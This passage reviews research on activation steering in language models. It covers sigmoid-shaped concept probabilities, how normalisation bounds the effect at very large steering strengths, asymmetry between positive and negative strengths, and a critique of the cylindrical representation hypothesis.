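Although the probabilities of single tokens peak, the total probability of the target concept always increases with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that it follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, possibly stretched along the α axis. In the example, the log-odds of a joyful token rise by 1.5 to 1.9 per unit of α from −2 to 4. The probability changes slowly at either end of that range and quickly in the middle.

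Such a sigmoid curve starts out almost flat, so it can look like the floor at zero that the ray view predicts. On that view, steering from a point on the negative side should have no effect until the coefficient becomes positive. But the probability of joy on the sigmoid also rises little at first, from 0.4% at α = −2 to 2.2% at α = −1. If a researcher samples 32 texts at each strength and one token decides each text, the expected number of joyful texts is 0.1 at the first strength and 0.7 at the second. The concept would seem absent at both, even though its log-odds rose about as fast there as anywhere else. A flat start in sampled text is therefore poor evidence for a ray, and the test should measure log-probabilities, where a real floor would show up as a kink.

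The theorem seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' result that steering leaves independent concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the two works differ in their assumptions and in what they measure. The example supports this. If "chair" also had an M of zero, its probability would keep the same ratio to that of "table" at every α, so steering would not affect the choice between the two words even though it lowered the average probability of each.

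### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. A language model wrote 500 texts expressing each concept. The negative examples were usually 500 texts that the steered model produced from an empty prompt.

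They then followed the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. When they steered a middle layer, most of these tokens rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising. This confirms the basic shape of the curves. Most of the tokens were also related to the concept, such as "murderous" and "terror" for evil. However, choosing tokens that are likely at a high strength leaves out most of the vocabulary, so this test gives little evidence about whether unrelated tokens peak first. The tokens that came to dominate had the most extreme values of M at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, so the later layers do change which tokens dominate.

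The sigmoid had weaker support. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the prediction "partially verified", meaning it was true more often than not. They used a language model to judge whether each steered text expressed the concept. Easy concepts such as joy gave cleaner curves than hard ones such as lying. The presence of evil in text from Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again, but the judge had counted texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed much of the early rise.

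Bas and Novak found a different curve when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and the scores usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

How the judges scored the texts may explain the disagreement. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a string of words like "happiness joyful laughter" would pass. Bas and Novak gave their judge a detailed description of each behaviour, which a broken text is less likely to satisfy. In their experiment, coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily as the strength increased. The later decline therefore probably reflects damage to the text. It doesn't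 show that a coefficient of 20 represents less of the behaviour than a coefficient of 5.

Bas and Novak also found that a larger separation between positive and negative examples did not predict better steering (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045). They describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so this result may not be about the length of v.

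### What remains at very large strengths

A real transformer normalises the final activation before it computes the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

W · LN(h + α·v + R(α))

where LN is the normalisation, W is the output matrix and R(α) collects the changes that later layers make. Each later component reads a normalised activation, so its output stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. The term α·v has no such bound and eventually outweighs the others. The logits then approach W·LN(v) for positive α and W·LN(−v) for negative α.

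The following example uses h = (0, 5) and v = (1, 0) and leaves out R(α). The third column gives the angle between the new activation and h.

| α | Activation | Angle from h | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, 5) | 45° | (1, 1) |
| 50 | (50, 5) | 84.3° | (1.41, 0.14) |
| 500 | (500, 5) | 89.4° | (1.41, 0.01) |
| −50 | (−50, 5) | 84.3°, on the other side | (−1.41, 0.14) |
| −500 | (−500, 5) | 89.4°, on the other side | (−1.41, 0.01) |

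Raising α from 5 to 50 turns the activation by another 39 degrees, but raising it from 50 to 500 adds only 5. In the limit, the last column approaches the same point for every h, so the prompt no longer matters. That point depends on the sign of α but not on its scale.

This matches measurements on a million tokens of ordinary web text, where the models' prediction error rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths.

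The limit follows from the normalisation alone, so it holds for any nonzero vector, including a random one. We can therefore learn very little about features from it. We can't use it to show that a feature's scale is a convention, as in the line view, or that its two signs have separate meanings.

The negative limit is easy to misread. With RMSNorm, LN(−v) is exactly −LN(v), so the limiting logits for negative α are the negatives of those for positive α. Suppose the positive limit gives "joyful", "table" and "of" the logits 3, 0 and −1. "Joyful" then has a probability of 94%. The negative limit gives −3, 0 and 1, and "of" has a probability of 72%. "Of" becomes the most likely word because its output vector points furthest against v, not because it means the opposite of joy.

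Real models behaved much like this. At α = −200, the most likely tokens were unrelated to the concept for all six concepts shown, including joy, depression and impoliteness. There was little reason to expect opposites such as sorrow or politeness, even from a signed direction, because the negative examples were ordinary text, so −v points from the concept towards ordinary text. At this strength, the output matrix also determines the result whether or not the feature has two poles.

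### Whether −α mirrors +α

Adding α·v to an activation and then subtracting it at the same layer restores the original. It is less clear whether +α and −α have equal and opposite effects when applied separately to that activation.

In the simplified model, a strength of 2 raises the log-odds of "happy" against "table" by 2, and a strength of −2 lowers them by 2. The changes in probability are not symmetric. The probability of joy rises from 10% to 72% at a strength of 2, a gain of 62 points, but at −2 it can fall by less than 10 points because it started at 10%. A researcher who counts joyful texts would conclude that the model is much easier to steer towards joy than away from it, even though the feature is equally responsive in both directions.

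This should make us cautious about reports that steering works better one way than the other. Bas and Novak cite Miehling and others as finding that such asymmetries are common. But Miehling and others seem to have steered models with prompts rather than vectors, in which case their results don't bear on the geometry of activations. Even with vectors, an asymmetry would be evidence about a feature only if it appeared in log-odds.

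In theory, small pushes in opposite directions reduce the model's overall accuracy equally. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that prediction error near α = 0 grows with α², with no linear term. A perfectly trained model already has minimal error, so a small push either way increases it. In the joy example, strengths of 0.1 and −0.1 both raise the expected error by about 0.002. At larger strengths the increases differ, reaching 1.20 for α = 2 and 0.68 for α = −2.

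Yang and colleagues report a case where the sign matters even at low strengths. They steered Gemma-2-2B-it at layer 20 and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Some methods slightly improved the score at small positive strengths, but the gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the vectors. If any weak disturbance improved the score, the reversed vectors would have improved it too. They infer that the added concepts interact with the abilities that MMLU tests.

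This doesn't contradict the theorem, because training doesn't optimise MMLU and real models aren't perfectly trained. It also isn't evidence for two-sided features. If the score depends smoothly on the activation and the gain from a small positive push is real, a small negative push will normally cause a loss, whatever the vector represents. A negative push that removes the gain without causing a loss would be more interesting, since this would happen if later layers didn't respond to negative values. Yang and colleagues don't say how many methods showed each pattern.

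The test also measured a side effect of steering, the MMLU score, and did not measure whether negative steering produced opposite concepts. In the main experiment, each MMLU score was an average over vectors for 500 varied concepts. If the signed test averaged the same way, a consistent effect of sign suggests that the vectors share some component, perhaps because the same procedure generated all the training pairs. The effect might then come from that component and not from any of the 500 features.

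### When the same vector has the reverse effect

According to Bas and Novak, Tan and others found in 2024 that many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that for some "anti-steerable" behaviours the vector produced the reverse of what was intended. How well steering worked on individual inputs also depended heavily on accidental biases in the data.

A reversed steering effect does not necessarily undermine signed directions or rays, which both define which way is "more" of a feature. Adding α·v with a positive α always raises the coefficient of v, whatever the input, so the reversal must come from the later layers or from a vector that represents something other than the intended feature.

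Accidental biases could easily cause the second problem. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for honesty from multiple-choice questions, and the honest answer is usually option A. The vector will partly mean "choose A". On a new question where the honest answer is B, adding the vector may push the model towards A, the dishonest answer. Using examples where the honest answer is A and B equally often would remove this cause, so a reversal counts against the feature only if it persists under such controls.

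### The cylindrical hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for uneven results. They keep the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction but drop the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular, so steering one concept can also shift others.

For a given prompt, Gao and colleagues take the difference between the activation with an instruction to express the concept and the activation without it. This difference, the prompt's axis, is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose parts perpendicular to the axis cancel out. A steering vector estimated from other texts will usually not lie exactly along the axis, and they claim that its perpendicular part influences whether the concept appears. They summarise this part in a plane, which together with the axis forms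 the cylinder their account is named after. In some sectors of the plane the target concept dominates and steering works early, while in others competing concepts delay or suppress it.

Suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0), and two steering vectors are (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0). Both have length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the axis. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, one may succeed while the other fails, because they lie in opposite sectors. They would work equally well if only the push along the axis mattered. Gao and colleagues argue that one can predict the size of the perpendicular part from the axis, but not which sector is favourable, since different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

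They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In the first test, they split each steering vector into a part along the prompt's axis and a perpendicular part, then shrank the perpendicular part in steps. When they kept more of the perpendicular part, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength and the output also became invalid at a lower strength. They had predicted both effects.

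The ordinary linear view also predicts these results. Shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, so the same steering strength has a weaker effect. The axis for one prompt also contains much that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept's vector is (4, 0) and the axis for one prompt is (4, 3), where the 3 comes from incidental wording. Projecting (4, 0) onto that axis gives (2.56, 1.92), which contains less of the concept and more of the incidental wording. One shared direction would then explain why the perpendicular part helps. A better control would replace the perpendicular part with a random perpendicular vector of the same length.

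For the second test, Gao and colleagues derived a formula in which steerability is proportional to sinᵐθ·cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis. They did not know the exponents, so for each total m + n they chose the split between m and n that gave the highest correlation with the data. As the total increased, these correlations rose to a single peak and then fell. Choosing the best split raises the correlation even when the formula is wrong, and many smooth formulas would produce a single peak. The theory had also predicted a peak over the split for a fixed total, which is different from a peak over the total.

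The third test measured whether prompts with more similar axes also respond more similarly to steering. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues take this as support for unpredictable sectors. But the correlation would also be near zero if the measurements of when a concept first appears were noisy, or if there were no sectors.

Gao and colleagues also mapped the region around individual prompts. For each prompt, they optimised steering vectors at 20 different lengths to make the model produce a target sentence, and used the main directions of variation among these vectors as the axis and the plane. The loss was low on one side of the plane and high on the other, and these regions stayed in place along the axis. They report that this pattern isn't random. However, even a linear loss such as −x − y, with x along the axis and y in the plane, has this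 pattern, since a positive y gives a lower loss than a negative one at every x. The optimisation also picked directions that affect the loss, so some variation across the plane was almost certain.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that a steering vector's effect depends on more than its alignment with one axis, but it doesn't yet support sectors in particular. Even if the full hypothesis is right, it doesn't change the sign and scale of features, because Gao and colleagues define a concept as an ordered pair such as male⇒female and allow its contribution to be any real number, which makes each concept a signed direction.
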